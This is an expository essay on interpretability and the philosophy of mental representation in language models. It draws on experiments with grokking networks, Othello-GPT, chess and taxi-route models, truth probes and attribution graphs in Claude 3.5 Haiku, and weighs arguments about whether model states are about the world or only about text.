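One solution is to control what a model learns from. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained models only on text in which subjects stood next to their verbs, as in "The keys are". Such text fits equally well with a rule that verbs agree with their subjects and a rule that they agree with the nearest noun. After "The keys to the cabinet", the first rule gives "are" and the second gives "is". Millière and Buckner report that the models still made the verb agree with its subject when many words came between them, so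 the models learned the deeper rule even though their training text had not forced them to.

The way language models do simple arithmetic is less impressive. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that several models did sums using many individual units that each followed a crude rule, such as favouring answers within a certain range, rather than a single general method. The correct answer was usually the one that most of these rules favoured.

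### A network that learned to add

Researchers understand one much smaller network well enough to explain how it moved from memorising answers to calculating them. Neel Nanda and colleagues described this network, a single-layer transformer, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Its task was *modular addition*, which works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network added numbers from 0 to 112, with the count returning to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 came to 7.

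There are 113 × 113, or 12,769, such sums. The researchers trained the network repeatedly on about 30 per cent of them and kept the rest for testing. It soon got the training sums right but did very badly on the others, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After thousands more rounds on the same training sums, it began to get the others right too, and eventually solved nearly all of them. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

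When Nanda and colleagues examined the trained network, they found that it was using trigonometry. Its method was roughly this.

1. It turns each number a into an angle wa, which it stores as a sine and a cosine. Here w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, so that adding 113 to a number adds k full turns and leaves the position on the circle unchanged.
2. It combines the angles for a and b by the rules

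   cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb,
   sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), adds up the scores for several values of k, and favours the answer with the highest total.

For 100 + 20, the answer 7 leaves a difference of 113. That makes a whole number of turns, so the cosine is 1 for every k. The answer 8 scores almost as high when k is 1, about 0.998, which is why one value of k isn't enough. When k is 50, the answer 8 scores about −0.935. Adding the scores for these two values of k gives 2 for the answer 7 and about 0.06 for the answer 8.

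Removing the parts of the network's activity that carried these waves ruined its answers, so the network was using them. The trigonometric method formed gradually during the long period when test results were still poor, and the network lost the memorised answers only afterwards. The training procedure penalised large parameters, and memorising thousands of separate sums required larger ones than the trigonometric method did. Training therefore favoured the more general trigonometric method, even though both methods gave the right answer to every training sum.

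According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), Zhong and colleagues later found that some networks add by a different method from Nanda's. They named Nanda's method the "Clock" and the other the "Pizza". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) then argued that all such networks follow one general strategy, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets you find a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 15 leaves 2 when you divide it by 3, and 3 when you divide it by 5, it must be 8. In the networks, each unit responds to a roughly regular pattern of numbers, and only the right answer fits all the patterns.

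Each unit in the adding network follows a crude rule that fits many wrong answers, but together the units calculate the right one, even for sums that weren't in its training data. So finding crude rules inside a language model doesn't show that it lacks a general method. That also depends on how the rules combine, and in Nikankin's models they seem to combine less neatly than in the adding network.

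The adding network also has inner states that could be wrong in an understandable way. If a researcher replaced its angle for 100 with the angle for 101, the network should output 8 instead of 7. It satisfies Yetman's conditions, and it seems to satisfy the structural theories too, because the arrangement of its angles matches the arrangement of the numbers and explains why it succeeds. It learned this from examples alone, without having any needs. But modular addition, unlike language, has a perfect rule that fits into a few lines. The case proves that training can lead from memorisation to a method, but it doesn't prove that this has happened in any particular part of GPT-3.

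### How much language children and models need

Montemayor is right that children need much less data than language models. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes 100 million words as close to what a person might encounter in their first 13 years, or about 21,000 words a day. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, a person would need roughly 29,000 years at that pace to encounter as much text as GPT-3 was trained on. Wilcox et al. (2025) point out that many newer systems train on trillions of words.

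The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train language models on an amount of text closer to what a child encounters, usually 10 million or 100 million words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains that the challenge has a scientific aim as well as an engineering one, because researchers are more likely to learn something about people from experiments on such models.

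These small models learn a good deal of grammar. In a standard English test, a model is given two nearly identical sentences and must give the grammatical one a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best score in the competition's 2026 multilingual track was 80.75 per cent in early May. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found that models trained on similar amounts of text also learn many *constructions*, patterns that carry their own meaning, as in "the more, the merrier".

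They do much worse on knowledge of the world. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a score of 59.54 on a test of basic physical and social knowledge, where guessing would again score 50. That was the best result so far in the 100-million-word track. An abstract in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* reports that such models also fall short of children at *pragmatics*, working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

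A child can learn that a cup falls by dropping one, without having to learn it from sentences. Children also talk with people who respond to them, and they inherit brains shaped by evolution, while a language model starts from random parameters. In other ways, the comparison favours the models. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) notes that only 39 per cent of the text in the first BabyLM collections was suited to a child's development, and the rest included sources such as Wikipedia. The models can also go over the same text repeatedly, and two of those in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* went through their 10 million words ten times.

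The gap is good evidence that children learn differently from language models, and perhaps that they start with knowledge or biases the models lack. It is much weaker evidence about what a model has learned by the end of training. Someone who needed five hundred driving lessons to pass the test may drive as well as someone who needed twenty.

A huge amount of data can even favour a general method over memorisation. If the adding network had trained on twice as many sums, a table of the answers would have doubled in length while the trigonometric method stayed the same. The same should hold for any regularity in language that a model can capture with a rule, if the model lacks the room to store every example.

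But more data also makes it harder to tell whether a model has learned more than how to match behaviour. If a model answers a difficult question after training on trillions of words, it may have seen a similar question before, and nobody can easily check all that text. The best evidence about large models therefore comes from tests whose answers cannot have been in the training text, like Patel and Pavlick's rotated colours, and from examining how the network produces its answers.

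## What experiments find inside language models

Researchers can record every vector in a running language model, but they can't tell just by looking at the numbers whether they have to do with Paris or with punctuation. The two main ways to find out are to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts one piece of information from the vectors, and to change the vectors and see whether the output changes to match.

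### Probes, interventions and Harding's criteria

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model keeps track of whether a door in a story is open.

1. She runs the model on several thousand stories, records its vectors at one layer, and labels each vector with the true state of the door.
2. She trains a probe to predict the label from the vector alone. The model itself stays as it was.
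3. She tests the probe on stories that she kept out of its training.
4. She does the same with a model of the same design whose parameters are random. Even a random network passes on some information about its input, so what matters is how much better the probe does on the trained one.
5. She alters a vector so that the probe reads "closed" instead of "open", and checks whether the model continues the story as if the door were closed.

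Many researchers prefer a *linear* probe, which only computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. A more complex probe can do more of the calculation itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the network did the work. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an extreme case, in which a probe might recover the list of moves in a board game from a network's vectors and then work out the position itself, using rules it learned in its own training. The probe would give the right position even if the network had never computed it. The fifth step guards against this error.

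The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), proposes three criteria for saying that a network's inner state represents some property of its input:

- *information*: the state carries information about the property;
- *use*: the network uses that information to perform its task;
- *misrepresentation*: the state could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

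She turns each criterion into a test. A successful probe is enough for information. If Z is the property, h the vector and L the probe's average penalty in bits, then

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − L.

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the vector, and I(Z; h) is how much the vector reduces it. If the door is open in half of the stories, H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe's average penalty is then 0.1 bits, the vectors must carry at least 0.9 bits about the door.

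To test whether a model uses a piece of information, a researcher removes it and leaves everything else unchanged. If the model uses it, the output should get worse in a predictable way. After "The man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. Without the information that the subject is singular, it should give them about half each. If it switches to "was" instead, the researcher has disturbed something other than number.

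The test for misrepresentation starts from a mistake the model makes. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects one of its internal states wrongly marks "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, changing that state to mark the word as a noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

Changing one property in a vector while leaving everything else alone is hard, because the vector carries information about many properties and researchers can only check the ones they think of. Harding therefore treats her tests as ideals that real experiments approximate. Yetman objects that she ties representation to a single task, whereas a map of Toronto helps to explain any journey across the city. Most experiments so far do test a single task.

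### Othello-GPT

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of Othello, each a random series of legal moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). The network received only the names of the squares where players put their discs, such as "C5" or "E6". It was not given the rules or the layout of the board, such as the fact that C4 is next to C5.

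In Othello, placing a disc flips all the opposing discs trapped in a straight line between it and another of the player's discs. Every move must flip at least one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this makes the game a good test, because the network can't determine the color of each disc just by looking up who played on each square. A black disc placed on E5 three moves ago may be white by now.

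The network's most probable next move was illegal 93 per cent of the time before training and only 0.01 per cent of the time afterwards. Li and colleagues then trained another copy on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves, leaving out about a quarter of all possible games. When they tested this copy on games with all four openings, only 0.02 per cent of its moves were illegal, so it can't have memorised the games.

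They next trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong at every layer. A slightly more complex probe got only 1.7 per cent wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on a random network.

To test for use, they took a partly played game and chose one square, say E6, with a white disc on it. They adjusted the network's vector x in small steps, each of which made the probe more confident that E6 was black:

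x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x.

Here L is the probe's penalty when the altered board is treated as the right answer, and α is the step size. They then let the network finish its calculation and compared its most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Changing E6 to black makes some moves legal and others illegal. The network's predictions changed to match, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the alteration.

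The researchers repeated the experiment with boards that can't arise in any legal game. The network had never received a series of moves leading to such a board, so it could not have memorized an answer, yet it made even fewer errors.

A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. The network marks each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. To read off the colour, a probe also has to work out whose turn it is and reverse its answer after every move, which a linear probe can't do because it only weights and adds. When Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to label squares "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, it labelled 99.6 per cent of them correctly. They could also change a disc's owner in the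 network's representation by adding a single vector to its activity at each layer, or erase the disc by adding a different vector.

| Change to the inner board | Errors if the network ignored it | Errors after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of a disc, possible boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Colour of a disc, impossible boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Owner of a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
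| Disc erased (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Othello-GPT clearly meets Harding's criterion of information. It also meets the criterion of use very well, because replacing some of the information about the board inside the model changes its moves to match. This is a harder test than removing the information and checking whether the output gets worse. The model meets the third criterion at least in principle, since after the change its inner board no longer matches the actual game, and its moves follow the inner board.

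The finding extends beyond one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned very similar features of the board, and that they could match up to 99 per cent of these features to the board without labelled examples.

### Many local rules

Li and Nanda's experiments did not establish how the network works out the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a research report posted online in 2024, argues that it uses many separate rules, each about a small part of the board. Roughly, one rule is that if the opponent has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. A move is legal when one of 1,036 patterns of discs is on the board. For about three-quarters of these patterns, the report identifies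 a single unit in the later layers that detects the pattern almost perfectly.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* does not rule out a single short algorithm alongside these rules. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, extended the idea by fitting a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board to each unit. These questions described 913 of the 2,048 units in one layer well. They then switched off the units for one pattern that makes a square legal. The network's probability for that square fell by 0.057 on average when that pattern was on the board, and by 0.031 when a different pattern made the square legal. So the units do roughly what their rules describe, but other parts of the network must also contribute.

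Almost all of these rules are about the board, so they don't show that Othello-GPT lacks a model of it. "B4 is occupied", for example, is a fact about a square, not about the latest token. The rules also fitted about equally well when Singh and colleagues replaced the true board with the network's own inner board, as read by probes.

A commenter on the 2024 report pointed out that even a well-organized program for checking legal moves would look like many unrelated local checks if a computer ran them all at once. Others noted that a transformer's design leaves little alternative to local rules. The obvious method starts from the opening position and updates the board after each move, which can take up to sixty steps in a row, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers. The rules are therefore evidence against a simple general method for working out the board, but only weak evidence that the model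 doesn't represent the board.

Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the network sometimes arrived at the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where its inner board was fully correct. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be good enough. But changing the inner board still changed the predicted moves in these positions, with about 0.11 errors on average. The network seems to use both the board and shortcuts.

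### Chess and the limits of high scores

Networks trained on chess seem at first to confirm the Othello results. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) describes a network trained on 16 million human games. It predicts a legal move 99.8 per cent of the time, and a linear probe can recover the board position from its vectors.

Even so, at that rate a player who makes 40 moves will make an illegal one in about 8 per cent of games. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, set a stricter standard. They call a model *sound* if its chosen move is legal after every possible series of legal moves. To test this, they played the model against an opponent that always chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

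They trained 24 models on six collections of games, using four training methods, and tested each model in this way. None of the models was sound. One model was trained to predict the next token on 10 million random games. It made an illegal move in 17 per cent of games when its opponent played the moves to which the model gave the highest probability, and in 97 per cent of games against the hostile opponent.

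Soundness is a very demanding standard. People who play chess without seeing the board also make illegal moves, especially in strange positions, but that doesn't mean they have no idea where the pieces are. The result does show that a model can play legally in ordinary games even if its internal representation of the rules or the board fails in unusual ones.

### Taxi routes and orbits

Keyon Vafa and colleagues had made a similar point in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in New York. The models then gave directions between new pairs of places, and nearly every turn they proposed was one a driver could make.

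The team tested whether the directions were consistent with a single map. If two routes bring a taxi to the same junction, the same turns should be possible from there. If they end at different junctions, some series of turns should work from one but not the other. The models often failed these tests. When the researchers drew the map that best fitted a model's directions, it contained streets that don't exist, some of them passing over other streets. Vafa said that closing 1 per cent of the streets reduced accuracy from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent.

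A system can give good directions with a bad map because a driver can go straight on at most junctions, which lets the system propose many possible turns without knowing where it is. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that even a completely wrong model can predict the next token well, and that a probe can make a faulty world model look sound. The training data also matter. Both Li's group and Vafa's found that networks learned the rules of Othello better from random games than from expert ones, probably because experts seldom play moves that are legal but bad.

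In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' later positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and looked for a formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force falls with the square of the distance. The formulas they found did not resemble Newton's law, and they differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

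This is good evidence that the network had not organised what it learned around Newton's law. But one can predict orbits without that law. Kepler accurately described the planets' paths decades before Newton explained them, and he surely represented where Mars was. The orbit experiment is therefore better evidence of which regularities a network has found than of whether it represents anything. In Harding's terms, the taxi and orbit studies mostly test what a network can do, and do not establish which inner states it uses to do it.

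### Places, dates and truth

Language models train on text about almost everything, so it is much harder to say what their inner states should match. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark chose facts with a clear structure. They gave models from the Llama 2 family the names of thousands of places and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the models' inner states. On a map, the predictions for places around the world formed recognisable continents. The probes were much less accurate for places within New York City. Similar probes could estimate when historical figures died and when songs, films and books came out.

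A probe might predict a place's location by reading off which country it is in, having learned in training where each country lies. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also tested probes on countries they had left out of the training data. The predictions were worse but still better than chance, which suggests that the model's vectors contain some geography beyond the names of countries. However, most of this evidence is about what information the vectors contain, rather than whether the model uses it. To show use, researchers would want to alter the model's internal representation of Paris so that it places the city in Spain, and find that the model then gives different directions, train times and neighbouring towns.

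Other researchers have looked for a state that tracks whether a statement is true, which would be closer to a belief than anything in Othello-GPT. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements labelled true or false, about subjects such as cities and chemical elements. Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They paired each statement with its negation and trained a probe to make the following penalty as small as possible:

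(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the probe gives to the statement and its negation. The first part is small if they add up to 1, as they should when exactly one is true. The second part penalizes the probe for giving both a probability of one-half.

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Probes like Azaria and Mitchell's, trained on statements without "not", did badly on negated versions of similar statements. Negating a statement reverses whether it is true, so these probes had not found truth. Probes like Burns's could achieve a small penalty and still be poor at telling true from false. Levinstein and Herrmann pointed out that many other properties fit the formula just as well. For example, if most people believe a statement, most people don't believe its negation, so a probe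 might find what people commonly believe instead of what is true.

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that probes carried over to new subjects better when their training included statements together with their opposites. They could also push a model towards treating a false statement as true by changing its vectors, which is evidence that the model uses the information in them. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation for why earlier probes had failed to carry over. They found one direction in the vectors that separates true statements from false ones in general, and another whose relation to truth reverses when the statement contains a negation. A probe trained only on statements without "not" mixes the two directions.

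Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four standards for belief in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). Two of them, accuracy and use, correspond closely to Harding's information and use. The other two are *coherence*, whether the state treats related statements consistently, and *uniformity*, whether it works the same way across subjects. The early truth probes failed on coherence when researchers added the word "not" to statements.

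### Tracing a computation in a commercial model

Since 2025, researchers have been able to follow some computations in large commercial models step by step. They train a second network to break the model's activity down into *features*, each of which responds to something recognisable. They then work out which features strengthen or weaken which others on a particular prompt, and draw the result as a diagram called an *attribution graph*.

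Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used this method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active first and led to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced these features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more complete analysis of a more mundane task, predicting where each line ends in a text with limited line width. A person can see when a line is full, but the model receives only tokens, so it has to keep count of the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. In one of the paper's examples, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding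 "tin" would bring it to 46, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51.

Claude 3.5 Haiku does this well, and Gurnee and colleagues found a count of the characters in the current line inside it. As the count rises from 1 to 150, part of the model's activity moves along a curve that twists through about six dimensions. Ten features cover different stretches of the curve. For example, one responds most to counts of about 35 to 55, and the next to about 45 to 65. The researchers compare these features with place cells in the brains of mice. Some attention heads then line up the curve for the current count with a similar curve for the width of the line to estimate how many characters are left.

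They tested this in two ways. First, they erased the part of the activity that contains the count. The model became much worse at predicting the ends of lines and hardly worse at predicting anything else, which is almost exactly the result that Harding's test for use asks for. Then they substituted a different count c at the end of the 42-character line:

new activity = old activity − average activity at 42 + average activity at c.

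Changing the count this way was enough to change whether the model ended the line. Few experiments on full-sized language models come this close to the standard set by the Othello-GPT experiments.

### When the inner state is wrong

A state has accuracy conditions only if it can be wrong, so the most informative cases are those in which an inner state is wrong about the situation and the output matches the inner state. In the clearest example, researchers altered the board state inside Othello-GPT. The game so far has put a white disc on E6, but the altered inner board has a black one there, and the network predicts moves that would be legal only if the disc were black.

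But the researchers caused this error themselves, much as a surgeon might make a patient see a flash by stimulating the brain. When Li and colleagues first changed a disc on the network's inner board at the fifth layer, the next layer changed it back, presumably because the list of moves was still available. They had to repeat the change at each later layer before it lasted. The network therefore has some way of bringing its inner board back into line with the game.

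Othello-GPT also makes errors on its own. The rule about A4 gives the wrong answer when one of the discs on B4 and C4 belongs to the player about to move. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* reports that in these cases the inner board takes longer to become correct, but later layers eventually fix it. The rule therefore makes the internal state briefly wrong about the disc, but the network usually corrects the error before it affects the output.

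Errors that come from the input and reach the output are harder to find. Gurnee and colleagues found some in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they call visual illusions. Attention heads involved in counting attend to certain sequences of characters, which disrupts the model's estimate of its position in the line. Changing the text is enough to cause these errors, without altering the model's activity. This is much more like human misperception, and the process that produces the errors is otherwise reliable.

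Harding's test requires the opposite change: correcting a state must improve the output. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) comes close to this with the same line-breaking task. The researchers trained a network to make its inner count follow an ideal spiral, instead of training it directly to break lines correctly. For counts between 20 and 150, the fit to the spiral rose from 0.69 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. The network's line breaks also became more accurate, with an average error of 7.3 characters. Training directly on the task produced a smaller average error of 4.6 characters.

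The training changed the network's parameters, so it may have altered more than the inner count. To check, the researchers copied only the largest changes in activity at one layer back into the original network, which recovered about 68 per cent of the improvement. This is good evidence that the inner count had been limiting the network's performance. The change isn't quite a correction in Harding's sense, though, because a tidier spiral might make the count easier for later layers to use without making it more correct.

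Some of a chatbot's false statements may have a similar origin. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default to answer questions about people, and that features for familiar names suppress this refusal. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but the model couldn't answer correctly. They also activated these features for an invented person, Michael Batkin, and the model claimed that he played chess.

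The features misrepresented the model if they represent that it knows the answer, but not if they represent only that a name is familiar. In the second case, they were accurate about Karpathy, and the mistake came later. The frog and the pellet raise the same difficulty.

Experiments with chess models provide evidence on the other side. Balogh and Jelasity reasoned that if a model's moves depend on its inner board, an opponent who makes that board as inaccurate as possible should cause many illegal moves. They built an opponent that always chose the move that made a probe's reading of the board least accurate. All twelve models trained on random games made fewer illegal moves against this opponent than against one that played at random. For the model trained to predict tokens from 10 million games, the rates were 54 per cent against this opponent and 67 per cent against the random one. They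 conclude that in most of their models, the board that a probe can read does not causally affect the choice of the next move.

Their probes read the last layer, however, where the network has nearly finished choosing its move and may no longer need the board. Li and colleagues got their best results by starting in the middle of the network. A probe can also be wrong about a distant corner of the board that makes no difference to the next move. So the result doesn't refute the work on Othello, but it is a strong reason not to assume that the network uses everything a probe can read.

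The best of these experiments show that some networks contain states arranged like the squares of a board or the positions in a line of text, and that the output depends on these states as the arrangement would suggest. But Othello-GPT was given only lists of moves, and the state that researchers label "E6 is black" also corresponds to a fact about which tokens can come next. Under either description, we would expect changing the state to alter the predicted moves in the same way, so these experiments don't settle what the state is about.

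## Whether the inner states are about the world

An inner state of a language model can be neatly structured and affect what the model writes, yet still be about text rather than the things the text describes. Suppose a state, P, becomes active when someone asks for the capital of France and makes "Paris" the likely next token. P could be about the city, in which case it is accurate if Paris is the capital of France, or about text, in which case it is accurate if "Paris" is the word that usually follows such a question.

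Normally both conditions hold, so we can't tell from the model's correct answers which of them belongs to P. Williams separates them with an example about Poland, adapted here to France. Suppose the French government moves the capital to Lyon, but people haven't heard yet and still write that it is Paris, and nobody has retrained the model. P is now wrong if it is about the city, but still right if it is about text.

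### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each word is defined only by other words, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. Harnad called this the *symbol grounding problem* and had in mind an older kind of AI that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) raises the same question about networks that compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers. How can such a list be about Paris unless a person interprets it that way?

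They separate five things that people call grounding:

- *referential* grounding connects a representation with the thing itself, such as a thought of Paris with the city;
- *sensorimotor* grounding connects a word with stored sights, sounds and movements, such as the look of the Eiffel Tower;
- *relational* grounding connects a word with other words, such as "Paris" with "France";
- *communicative* grounding is what speakers do to make sure that they mean the same thing, for example that neither means Paris, Texas;
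- *epistemic* grounding connects words with entries in a store of facts.

Harnad's solution was sensorimotor grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a stored image of the Eiffel Tower is just another representation, so we would still have to explain what makes it about the tower. Related words, a partner's understanding and a database all raise the same problem. A few words like "and" may get their meaning entirely from their role in reasoning, but for the rest, only referential grounding connects representations to things.

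Their argument that language models can have it runs roughly as follows:

1. An inner state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state has the function of carrying it.
2. Some states of language models carry information about the world, by way of the people who wrote the training text.
3. The models use this information to produce their answers.
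4. Some kinds of training favour these states because they help the model to get the world right, and this gives them the function of carrying the information.
5. So some states of language models are about the world.

The experiments on Othello-GPT and similar networks don't show that the models understand anything. A network could represent something without understanding it, just as cells in the visual cortex represent edges without knowing what an edge is. But the experiments are good evidence for the third premise, so the dispute is mainly about the second and fourth.

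### From the city to the model

Paris affects a model trained on text alone only indirectly, through people whose writing about the city shapes the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with how most people come to think about enriched uranium, which they have never been near but have learned of from others. Goldstein and Levinstein add that a state can carry information about something that didn't cause it. For example, a fall in air pressure causes both a barometer's reading and a storm, so the reading carries information about the storm.

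Williams sees a serious difficulty here because people often write about things that are absent, long gone or invented, so the word "Paris" is a poor sign that Paris is nearby. But P doesn't have to indicate that. It concerns the lasting fact that Paris is the capital, and how often people write this depends on whether it is true.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate the sceptical view with an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and starts to answer them itself. The octopus has never come across a coconut, so it seems to have no way to represent one, however sensibly it replies. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm opinion about the octopus, but they point out that a sufficiently intelligent one could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists did about things too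 small to see. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that language models do this.

Even if information about Paris reaches the model, P carries at least as much information about text. This is the problem of distal content again, with words in place of the image on the retina. We can't determine from information alone whether P is about the city or the words that come between the city and the model, so the argument depends on the fourth premise.

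### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main case concerns training on human preferences. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and choose the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones. It strengthens a state like P because P helps the model give true answers, so P acquires the function of tracking a fact about France. The model can still make mistakes, which count as misrepresentations just as a beaver's false alarm does.

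Williams agrees that this stage of training matters. Next-token prediction doesn't penalise a likely continuation for being false, but judges can reject an answer because it is false.

But judges can reward only what they believe to be true. If the capital had moved in secret before the training, they would still have preferred "Paris". So the training may have favoured P because the judges thought Paris was the capital, not because it was. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that careful judges look things up, so they prefer "Paris" because it is the capital. This is a good answer for questions that the judges check. When they rely on common opinion, their belief explains their choice equally well whether or not it is true. Human feedback therefore probably gives some states a function that concerns the world, but it is unclear whether it does so for others.

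The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that language models were already impressive before this stage. He thinks it would be odd if a relatively marginal procedure gave them intentionality. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system's impressiveness has little to do with whether its states are about anything, since even quite simple animals have states that are about things.

This seems right, but their view has a strange consequence, which they accept. Suppose one model learns only from predicting text, another also learns from human feedback, and by an extraordinary coincidence both end up with exactly the same parameters. Any state that owes its function to the feedback is about the world only in the model that received it. No experiment on the two networks could reveal this difference, just as no examination could distinguish Davidson from the Swampman. On this theory, experiments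 on a model's inner states can't establish what those states are about unless we also know how developers trained the model.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to write about a fact than there are facts. Suppose people ask for the capitals of 200 countries in 1,000 phrasings. A network that stored every combination of country and phrasing would need 200,000 entries. One that stored each capital once and learned to recognise the phrasings would need about 1,200. Training favours the more compact method, and so favours states that track whatever produced the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to happen only in limited areas, with Othello-GPT as the best example because strict rules determine which moves can appear in a game.

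Economy doesn't settle what P is about, because the single entry for France takes up the same space whether it stands for the city that is France's capital or for the word that completes sentences about the capital. Millikan's question is what had to be true for the later layers to succeed when they used P in training. The next token had to be "Paris". For a model trained only to predict text, the next token plays the part that food plays for the frog. The fact that Paris is the capital explains why "Paris" so often came next, but that doesn't make P about the city. A pond may explain why there are flies for the frog to eat, and nobody thinks the frog's state is about the pond.

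The best reply is that a system whose task concerns text can still represent the world as a step towards completing that task. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model might need some grasp of physics to predict the words of a physics textbook. Williams describes a model that has to continue a text in the style of someone bad at geography. It might first work out the real capital of a place and then replace it with a plausible mistake. Whether a particular model takes such a step is an empirical question.

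### Which structure explains success

Williams splits the requirement that a system exploit a structural match into two conditions. First, later processing must respond to the relations among the inner items. If differences in redness among your neurons happened to match differences in height among your friends, your brain wouldn't be exploiting the match, because it doesn't respond to the colour of its cells. Second, the match must explain the system's success. Distances between patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that wouldn't explain how the frog catches prey.

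Jack Merullo and colleagues found a vector that some language models add when they turn "Poland" into "Warsaw". When they added the same vector during prompts about other countries, it tended to make "Beijing" more likely for China and "Mogadishu" more likely for Somalia. The vector had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so it isn't the whole mechanism, but the result suggests that these models sometimes use a general relation between countries and capitals.

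The second condition is harder to test because the words "France" and "Paris" are related in much the same way as France and Paris. Williams proposes looking for cases where the relations between words differ from the relations between places. For example, people may well mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. Researchers could move a model's inner states closer to the pattern of real capitals, and separately closer to the pattern of words that occur together. If the first change improves performance more, the model was probably relying on the pattern of real capitals. Better performance means more probable tokens if the model has only learned to predict text, and more accurate answers if it has also had human feedback on accuracy.

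Chen and colleagues did part of this experiment in 2023. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from models' inner states, then pushed those states towards or away from the right coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming a city's country, and pushing them closer made the models slightly better. Williams points out that the team scored the answers for truth, although the models had only learned to predict text. The team also didn't test the rival pattern of words. So the experiment is good evidence that the models used these states, but weaker evidence that they used them because the states matched real geography.

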